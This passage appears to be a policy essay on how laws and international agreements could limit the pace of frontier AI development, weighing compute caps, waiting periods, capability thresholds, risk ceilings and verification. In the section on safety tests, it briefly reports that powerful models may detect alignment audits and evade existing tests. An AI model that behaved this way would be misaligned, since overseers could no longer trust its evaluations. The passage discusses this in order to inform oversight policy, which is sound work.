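Preemption by Congress would be much harder to challenge, and its wording could determine whether any state can limit the pace of AI development. The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, which would almost certainly have included a limit on training. The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state limit on the pace of development doesn't clearly fall into any of these areas, so the bill might allow one, although companies would probably sue.

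Trahan's new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. This is called a floor because states could add stronger protections. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are weaker, and that could be hard when a law is stricter than the federal one in one respect and looser in another.

The best argument for a single national law is that companies operate in every state. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel on 1 December that conflicting definitions and duties fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to freezing state laws while the technology changes, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

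Bullock's position seems the most sensible. He would accept losing state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports in exchange for strong federal versions. He opposed the June draft because it might also have overridden state laws that it did not replace.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take control in January. This makes broad preemption much less likely, but they still can't regulate AI alone. They need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that stop a filibuster from blocking a bill. To override a veto, they need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

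Trump can therefore still stop almost any AI law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a chance to pass only light regulation. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that the president needs, such as the annual defence bill, but they disagree among themselves about whether to license AI companies, tax them or make them easier to sue.

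Public opinion may help AI regulation pass. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. However, people can want more regulation without wanting slower development. None of the three speakers on the December panel was confident that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year.

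Congress can investigate companies much sooner than it can regulate them. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The companies can ignore this request, but from January the committees will be able to issue subpoenas.

### Can a statute keep up with AI?

Congress has moved slowly on the Great American AI Act draft. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 of the pieces had cleared the House Science Committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act still had not had a hearing. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, Anthropic finished training three new models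 between July and October.

Supporters of legislation reply that Congress needs to act only once if it lets an agency write the details. The FRONTIER Act would give a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum standards for safety frameworks and write rules for licensing verifiers. Bullock adds that a regulator takes years to build, so Congress should start before it knows exactly what it will need. Delegating the details addresses the complaint that law can't adapt, but it doesn't make the first law much easier to pass.

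Definitions can go out of date too. A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations will catch more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and it will miss dangerous ones if better methods let developers build them with fewer calculations. The FRONTIER Act deals with only the first problem. The summary from Trahan's office says the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by rule, but it doesn't mention lowering them. The EU's law is better designed in this respect because the Commission can change its threshold in either direction and can also designate a model below it.

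An expiry date is another way to keep a law from lasting longer than it is useful. Preemption in the Great American AI Act draft would end after three years, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the audit and disclosure duties would end then too unless Congress renewed them. The deadline would push Congress to look at the evidence again. It would also help opponents of the safety rules, because the rules would lapse if Congress did nothing, and doing nothing is usually easier for Congress than passing a law.

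The objection about the cost to small firms has the best answer, since the bills exempt those firms from the most expensive duties. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can afford an annual audit. The FRONTIER Act's size limits may exempt too much. A start-up could raise $10 billion from investors and spend it all on building superintelligence, but without a product to sell, its revenues would stay below $50 million, so it would need neither a framework nor an audit. The Secretary of Commerce could still issue an emergency order against it, but might not know enough to do so in time.

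Regulators also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. The draft Great American AI Act would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office that tests models, $100 million a year and let it pay experts more than ordinary civil servants earn, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anthropic is reportedly paying twice that amount each year for Accenture to evaluate it.

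Licensed auditors would let the government use experts it can't afford to hire. Companies would still pay the auditors, but the risk of losing their licences would give auditors a reason to be honest. Bullock thinks Illinois lacks the staff to run such a system but the federal government could run one. Schruers says lawmakers first have to decide what an AI audit should measure.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists and regulators can't yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so judging models case by case would let companies carry on dangerously with official approval. If Westover and Sheffield are right, more money and better auditors won't be enough. A limit on computing power, or on how quickly a company may use a new model to build the next one, would depend less on such judgements, because an inspector would mainly have to check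 what the company had done with its chips.

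## How could a rule set the speed of AI development?

Nobody can measure the speed of AI development directly, so every proposed limit applies to something else, such as the computing power used to train a model or the number of days since its training ended.

| Design | What does it measure? | Who checks? | What happens at the limit? | How could a company get round it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Calculations used in training | Inspectors with access to data centres | The training run stops | Use better algorithms, or split one run into several |
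| Capability thresholds | Test scores | A public agency or licensed assessors | Training or release waits for better safeguards | Hide what the model can do |
| Waiting period | Days since training ended, and which models researchers use | Evaluators who can read access logs | The new model stays out of capability research | Call capability research safety work |
| Minimum compute shares | How a company divides its chips | Auditors with usage records | Capability research gets only what is left | Relabel the work |
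| Ceiling on assessed risk | The estimated monthly chance of catastrophe | Outside assessors | The company slows down until the estimate falls | Withhold evidence from the assessors |

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) summarises the AI Futures Project's four options: a temporary pause during which all compute serves customers, minimum compute shares, a nine-month lag on the models that companies use for AI research, and a cap on assessed risk.

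### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
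2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days at first, a company can't use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
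5. **Capability thresholds.** The agency sets levels of ability beyond which a company can't train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety.

Only the waiting period and the thresholds would set the pace of development. The other principles would give regulators evidence and let them stop a particular model. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet say how much they would slow it.

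### A cap on training compute

Compute is the easiest of these to check, because frontier training needs many chips in a few large data centres. A cap on compute could stay fixed or rise on a schedule. Gan cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is 64-fold growth in three years. A cap that doubled every 18 months would allow only fourfold growth over the same period.

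But a cap goes out of date as companies find more efficient methods, just as the compute thresholds in today's laws do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks greater efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A cap would also push researchers to look for such methods. The regulator could lower the cap as methods improved, but it would first have to find out about methods that companies keep secret.

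In his essay, Amodei mentions limiting the compute companies use to improve capabilities but prefers capability thresholds, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### Capability thresholds and perplexity

A threshold based on what a model can do would still cover a capable model that took fewer calculations to train. But it is hard to find a measure that works for every company and doesn't go out of date, because models keep reaching the top of existing tests.

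OpenAI suggested one in the essay by Altman and Brockman, published hours after Amodei's. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Companies would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to test monitorability, meaning how well people can see and understand what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. The essay doesn't say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

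To measure capability, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p) over the whole text

Perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing blindly among four tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

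OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes OpenAI's own scores (Pachocki, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports which abilities appeared at each level. The perplexities below assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
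| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but OpenAI expects new ones |

Pachocki wants companies to promise not to cross shared limits until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He leaves the choice of the first limit to the industry.

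Perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies, partly because companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that −ln(p) adds up to 80 for each. One company cuts the passage into 100 tokens, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.80. The other cuts it into 80 longer tokens, which gives 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem.

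Differences in the test text are harder to fix. OpenAI scores its models on its own internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Rivals can't see that code, and a model trained on more programming would predict it better without necessarily being more capable overall. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no comparable figures are available from other companies. A regulator could get much closer to a common scale by testing every company's models on the same secret text.

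Even a perfect comparison would miss gains from later training and longer reasoning, because perplexity measures pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and OpenAI admits that it had little test data.

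Regulators also can't tell from a perplexity score which dangers to expect. Pachocki concedes that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which level, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Perplexity seems most useful as a warning that a company's models have advanced a lot since anyone last checked them.

### A waiting period

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days. With a 90-day wait, researchers would have to use an older model for the first 90 days of work on the successor, and the new model could help for only the last 30. With a 60-day wait, it could help for 60 days, and with Anthropic's voluntary 14-day bar, it could help for 106. If the company finished a model every 60 days, a newer model would replace each one before its 90-day wait ended.

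A 90-day wait causes much less than 90 days of delay per model, because research continues with the older model. The lag proposed by the AI Futures Project allows a rough estimate of the effect. Gan again assumes that takeoff would take 18 months at full speed. By Gan's equations, it would take about 21.5 months if researchers always had to use models three months old, and about 25.5 months with the proposed nine-month lag. So a wait as long as Amodei proposes might lengthen takeoff by about a fifth.

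Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day version hopelessly small. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe thing to do is stop. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that there are six more generations of models before AI reaches the most dangerous levels. Six waits of 14 days would then total 84 days, and six waits of 90 days would total 540, though the real delay would be shorter in both cases.

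A compulsory wait is simple to check, since an evaluator can look at which models researchers used and when. It would also keep working as AI improved. According to an article in Lawfare, AI is likely to automate much of the work of complying with regulations, but better AI may not make a compulsory wait any less burdensome.

The rule would need careful definitions. Amodei's wait applies only to models that are much more capable than earlier ones, so a company could try to avoid it by making a big advance in several small steps. It could also keep training a model and claim the model was never finished. The exemption for safety work is another weak point, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. UA.News says Amodei wants the exemptions to be narrow.

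### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project's example rule would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves 5% for making models more capable, compared with the 50% that Gan assumes in a race. By Gan's equations, reducing the share to 5% would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 33.

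Companies might resist this rule less than a pause, because they could go on selling their existing models. But an auditor would have to decide what each batch of chips was for, and much of the work has more than one purpose. A company could set up a subsidiary that paid to use its models for AI research, and then count that compute as customer use. Outsiders could see from publications that the safety research exists, but they would struggle to tell whether it needed a quarter of the company's chips.

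### A ceiling on assessed risk

Under the AI Futures Project's last option, outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and no company could exceed 1% a month. That sounds strict, but it allows a lot of risk in total:

1. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months.
2. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58%.
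3. The rule therefore permits a cumulative risk of about 42%.

If the companies' risks were perfectly correlated, so that either all three failed or none did, the total would be about 17%. If the risks were independent and slower development stretched the 18 months to 30, the total could reach about 60%. To keep the total below 5% over 18 months, each company's risk would have to stay below about 0.1% a month.

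These figures are the most risk the rule would allow, and the actual risk would be lower whenever companies were below the ceiling. In Gan's scenario, even racing companies stay below a similar ceiling for the first 13 months. Still, a limit on total risk would be safer than a monthly one, because a company couldn't increase the risk it was allowed by taking longer.

Assessors also cannot measure this risk directly. They would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, partly from evidence the company supplied, and two careful assessors could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

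### What if safety research is slow?

Extra time reduces the danger only if safety researchers use it well. Gan tests how well six rules work when nobody knows how productive safety research is. The regulator promises to cap risk at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and to ensure that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake.

In the AI Futures Project's worked example, a race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a strict safety regime cuts this to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a one-year pause and calculates that each month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of all later danger to give that result. Gan then asks what happens if this figure is wrong.

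| Rule | Setting in Gan's scenario | Longest delay | What suffers if safety research disappoints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 25% for safety, 7.7% left for capability research | 12 months | Safety |
| Pause, with all compute for customers | One year | 12 months | Safety |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | One year | 12 months | Safety |
| Lag on research models | 21 months | 12 months | Safety |
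| Safety share taken from customers | Capability research unchanged | None | Safety |
| Risk ceiling | About 1.6% a month per company | 12 months, if research is as productive as estimated | The deadline |

Most of these rules fix how a company uses its compute, and this also fixes when its models arrive. If safety research disappoints, the models arrive on schedule but are more dangerous. Take a one-year pause at the start with an ordinary safety effort and, for simplicity, no growth in compute. If the risk at full speed is 75%, Gan's equations give these results:

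- If safety research is twice as productive as estimated, the pause cuts the risk to 17%.
- If it is half as productive, the risk falls only to 57%.
- If it achieves nothing, the risk rises to about 76%, because existing models remain slightly dangerous while everyone waits.

A risk ceiling does the opposite. It keeps the danger down by letting the delay grow, and below a certain productivity it can't meet the deadline at all. Gan calculates this point as follows:

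1. Without any safety research, running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger 5.84 times.
2. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.94 months at the estimated productivity, or 17.2 months in total.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months at full speed plus 12 months of delay.
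4. 17.2 divided by 30 is 0.57. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, no rule can keep both promises.

The real requirement is higher, because a company that puts all its compute into safety never builds the final model. Under Gan's best general strategy, the company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as estimated. It spends a year only on safety research, then develops models at the pace it would otherwise have followed while its spare compute still goes to safety. At 69% productivity, the risk falls to 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months. I doubt that any company could survive this without public money. If safety research is as productive as estimated, a milder version needs only 7.5 months of learning first, and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years.

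Stopping all further development may also not be enough to comply with a ceiling on risk. If an existing model is already too dangerous, the company would have to restrict it or switch it off. This is a good reason to act early, although safety research may become more productive once there are stronger models to study. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger in a race comes in the last three months.

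These numbers, like those in Gan's racing model, rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements. The critical productivity levels stay the same if the risk at full speed is 10% instead of 75%, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. A fixed ceiling would be easier to meet if AI were less dangerous. The model also assumes that companies follow the rule. The percentages are less reliable than the general lesson that a regulator shouldn't promise both a level of safety and a date if it doesn't know how productive safety research is.

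### Does a pause store up faster progress?

During a pause, companies can keep collecting chips, data and ideas. Critics of pausing call this an overhang and fear that progress will jump when the pause ends, leaving less time to notice problems.

Gan's scenario shows how large the effect could be. As in Gan's racing model, growing compute doubles research speed every 12 months. Suppose a company stops capability research for the first year and then returns to its usual share of compute. It finishes after:

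12 × log₂(2 + 2^1.5 − 1) = 23.2 months

A 12-month pause therefore delays the end by only about five months. The company also goes through all the dangerous stages in about 11 months instead of 18.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it.

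One reply is that the rule could continue after the pause ends. If the company in this example then used an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half, it would follow its original path exactly one year late. The extra chips could go to customers or safety research. A waiting period or a limit that rises gradually would also avoid a sudden restart.

Some kinds of progress can't build up during a pause. A company can't use a stronger model to speed up its research if it hasn't trained that model. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, although demand from customers would probably keep them buying.

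Safety knowledge builds up too. At the estimated productivity, if the company moved its research compute to safety for a year, it would remove nearly 90% of the later danger, though the faster restart would undo some of this. The overhang is a strong objection to a pause that ends abruptly and leaves safety research no better off, but a much weaker objection to a rule that continues to limit research afterwards.

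### Are safety tests good enough?

Capability thresholds and risk ceilings need tests that can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Their proponents admit that the current tests are poor. Pachocki expects current alignment audits to become less reliable as models get better at detecting tests, according to Free Press Journal. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants companies to spend some of the extra time on better tests, partly because powerful models may evade the existing ones. The rules would therefore have to slow companies down before the tests they depend on were ready.

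*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues against waiting for good tests, since the science of AI risk could easily take decades to mature. It suggests that companies adopt rough rules early and keep revising them, much as they release and improve their products. This works well when a bad test leads to a small accident that people can learn from, but badly if the first failure is a catastrophe.

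When tests are weak, the result depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. An inconclusive test lets a model through if the regulator must prove it dangerous, but stops it if the company must prove it safe. Amodei's thresholds lean towards making the company prove safety. Like the checkpoint Rodriguez describes, they could stop development for years if no company could prove its model safe, which is close to the pause Amodei rejects. Representative Greg Casar would accept that result. On the evening Amodei's essay appeared, Casar repeated his call to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

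Waiting periods and compute limits depend less on such tests, so it makes sense to combine one of them with capability thresholds. A waiting period may also improve the tests. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study a new model before that model helps build the next one. Ninety days may be too short to find a well-hidden flaw, so the agency's power to extend the wait could matter more than its initial length.

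## Can restraint hold between rival countries?

American limits on AI development wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so critics of pacing argue that such limits would give China the lead in AI, along with the military and economic power that comes with it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The strength of this objection depends on the size of the lead and on whether China would slow down too.

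### How long could America pause alone?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The AI Futures Project assumes an American lead of 4 to 8 months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

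A leader that stopped completely could stay ahead for longer than these figures suggest. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying is fast when there is a lot to copy, but it dries up as the follower gets close. If research speeds stayed constant, the time needed to catch a halted leader, divided by the original lead, would be:

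(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If the follower copies nothing, u is 0 and a six-month lead lasts six months. If copying supplies about 80% of its progress, u is 3.9 and the same lead lasts a year. Gan's main example, in which research speeds up over time, also gives a year.

That year could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, which again relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk, two racing countries face an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety work, the chance falls to 29%. If both pause, it falls only slightly further, to 27%.

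But these figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop the other country's. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, a pause by the leader alone lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%. The leader would also have lost its lead by the end of the year.

In this scenario, some domestic rules raise the chance of catastrophe. A monthly risk ceiling raises it from 80% to 97%, and a lag on the models used for research raises it to 87%. Both slow the leader mostly near the end, so the follower catches up just when both countries' models are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project's minimum compute shares lower the chance to 41%, because they spread the delay out and increase the amount of safety work. The China objection is therefore much stronger against some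 rules than others.

### Do export controls protect the lead?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but its policy keeps changing. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

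Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department began to close this loophole on 16 November. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies headquartered outside the United States now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. China threatened countermeasures. That week, Trump suggested that America could sell China the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, while members of Congress were working on a bill to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips.

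Gan estimates that using such controls to halve the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen the time it needs to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which it copies the leader would lengthen it to 14.9. The two policies aren't equally difficult, but the estimates suggest that American companies could do at least as much to protect the lead by guarding their research as controls on the follower's capacity would. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

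Export controls can make an agreement harder to verify. They give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and chips that never cross a border will be harder for foreigners to count.

### Does China want limits of its own?

China's government says it wants international rules for AI, but it doesn't appear to have offered to slow down. Its Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to play the central role and calls talks with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi could mean this sincerely while China builds AI as fast as it can.

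Washington doesn't appear to have offered a limit either. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. So nobody has tested whether China would accept a limit that also bound the United States. China has reason to be wary, since a freeze would keep it in second place, much as a freeze on nuclear tests favors the country with the most test data. But China would also suffer if anyone lost control of a powerful model.

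### Why an agreement to pause has a clock

Suppose both countries agree to stop capability research for three years while they continue safety research. Their AI models stop improving, so the gap between them doesn't change. But their data centres keep growing, so either country could improve its models faster if it cheated. At the growth rate in Gan's earlier models, if the country that is behind starts cheating a year into the pause, it has twice the research capacity it had at the beginning.

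The follower's breakout time, meaning how long it needs to gain a decisive lead in secret, therefore shrinks. Gan counts the lead as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen models. This takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 8.6 months a year later. The time falls by less than half because copying doesn't speed up with compute. Gan assumes that the leader's breakout time stays at 12 months throughout.

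Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. The example gives each of them these invented payoffs:

- 2.5 if both pause, before the cost of monitoring
- 3.2 for cheating successfully
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for staying paused while the other races

A country caught cheating gets 1.0, because its rival starts racing too. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%.
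2. The shorter the breakout time, the faster inspectors have to work to reach 32%. With Gan's numbers, this costs each country 10.34 divided by the breakout time in months.
3. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The breakout time must therefore be at least 10.34 / 1.5, or 6.89 months.
4. The follower's breakout time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, and after that the agreement is no longer worth its cost.

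| Months into the pause | Follower's breakout time (months) | Cost of monitoring | Payoff from pausing, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, which pays 1.0, than pay the inspectors.

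The date depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months, after which too little of the pause is left for cheating to succeed |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The other country needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 months |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader, and verify it | 25.5 months |
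| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 months |
| The leader's breakout time shrinks too | 12.4 months |
| The follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | It can't start |
| Both expect the leader to end up with 60% of the control over AI instead of half | 2.9 months |

Each extra month that a country needs to restart its own programme shortens the agreement by about four months. The last row shows a problem for a government that wants to bargain from strength, because a follower that expects a small share has less to gain from a deal and more to gain from cheating. America may therefore have to offer China something better than permanent second place.

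### What the example leaves out

The payoffs depend on how much each country values survival and control, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. The example also sets the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both countries pause and 40% if both race. In Gan's own takeoff scenario, those figures are 2.3% and 80%, and using them changes the result a lot. At first, a race would be so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join in. Its rival would know this, so the threat to resume racing would not deter cheating until safety research had made a race less deadly. With these figures, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

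The required level of monitoring is also surprisingly low. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, even if both countries spent everything they gained from cooperation on monitoring, a country that cheated from the first day would succeed about half the time. I doubt either country's generals would accept those odds.

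However, Gan may exaggerate the temptation to cheat. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule in month 36 and still finishes the takeoff period first. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for a cyberattack.

The precise dates are therefore not much use to a negotiator. But in every version of the model, the breakout time shrinks as long as the number of chips keeps growing. An agreement could stop this by limiting chip production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a limit, among other measures. One of its authors works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt.

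### How could each side check?

No single method would be enough, and governments have built very little of what they would need.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss | What exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns advanced chips, and where they are | Smuggled chips, and chips made secretly | Export licences and sales records, but no international registry |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether chips are training a model or serving customers | Undeclared sites, and ideas that researchers work out elsewhere | Nothing between countries; a few evaluators inside companies |
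| Power use | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Satellite images, building permits and grid records |
| Reports from insiders | Secret projects and new training methods | Projects with a few loyal staff; some reports may also be false | Legal protection in some places, such as California, but no international scheme |

A registry would have to follow each chip from the factory to its user. Al Ramiah and colleagues want sellers to check who their customers are and verify where the chips go after the sale. Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify the location of its chips, according to Lau and colleagues. Megaspeed's case suggests why tracking matters. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether the Singapore-based data-centre company had smuggled restricted chips to China. The department put the company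 on its trade blacklist only in November 2026, about a year after it handed the case to the Justice Department.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose chips that cannot exceed a set number of calculations or that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. They acknowledge that such hardware isn't ready. It also wouldn't restrict the chips that companies already own.

Power use is a good way to find a huge data centre, but a secret one could be much smaller. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, 8,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ calculations in a year, which is the threshold in the American state laws. They would draw about 11 megawatts, while the largest AI data centres draw hundreds. A country trying to overtake the leading AI developers would probably need many more chips, which would make it easier to catch. But better training methods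 would reduce the number of chips needed, and insiders may be the only people who could reveal those methods. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group exposed a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz that Iran had not yet declared to inspectors.

Inspection also carries a risk that Gan's model omits. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a data centre isn't training a new model may also learn how to build such a model, or where to attack. Neither country is likely to allow inspections unless inspectors can confirm a few agreed facts without seeing everything else, as they did when they counted covered warheads under New START.

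### A five-year pause, sabotage or a permanent lead

The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, relies on inspection. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when models matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips, and companies could train models only in audited data centres. Research would also be open to scrutiny.

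A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example, so Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring, slower chip production, or both. The plan does give the two countries several years to develop inspections before the pause begins. But the pause could come too late if AI starts improving itself quickly before 2029, which Amodei thinks is possible.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that countries could deter one another without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. A government might start with a cyberattack on a training run and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. They called this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

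Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects is attractive because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. But they would still have to find secret projects. They would also have to decide when a rival had gone too far, which is hard because AI progress is much more gradual than a missile launch. A country could spread its training over many sites to survive an attack, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

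Sabotage may work better for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one. In Gan's example, a country caught cheating still gets a payoff of 1.0. If sabotage reduced that payoff to zero, a 22% chance of detection, rather than 32%, would be enough to deter cheating.

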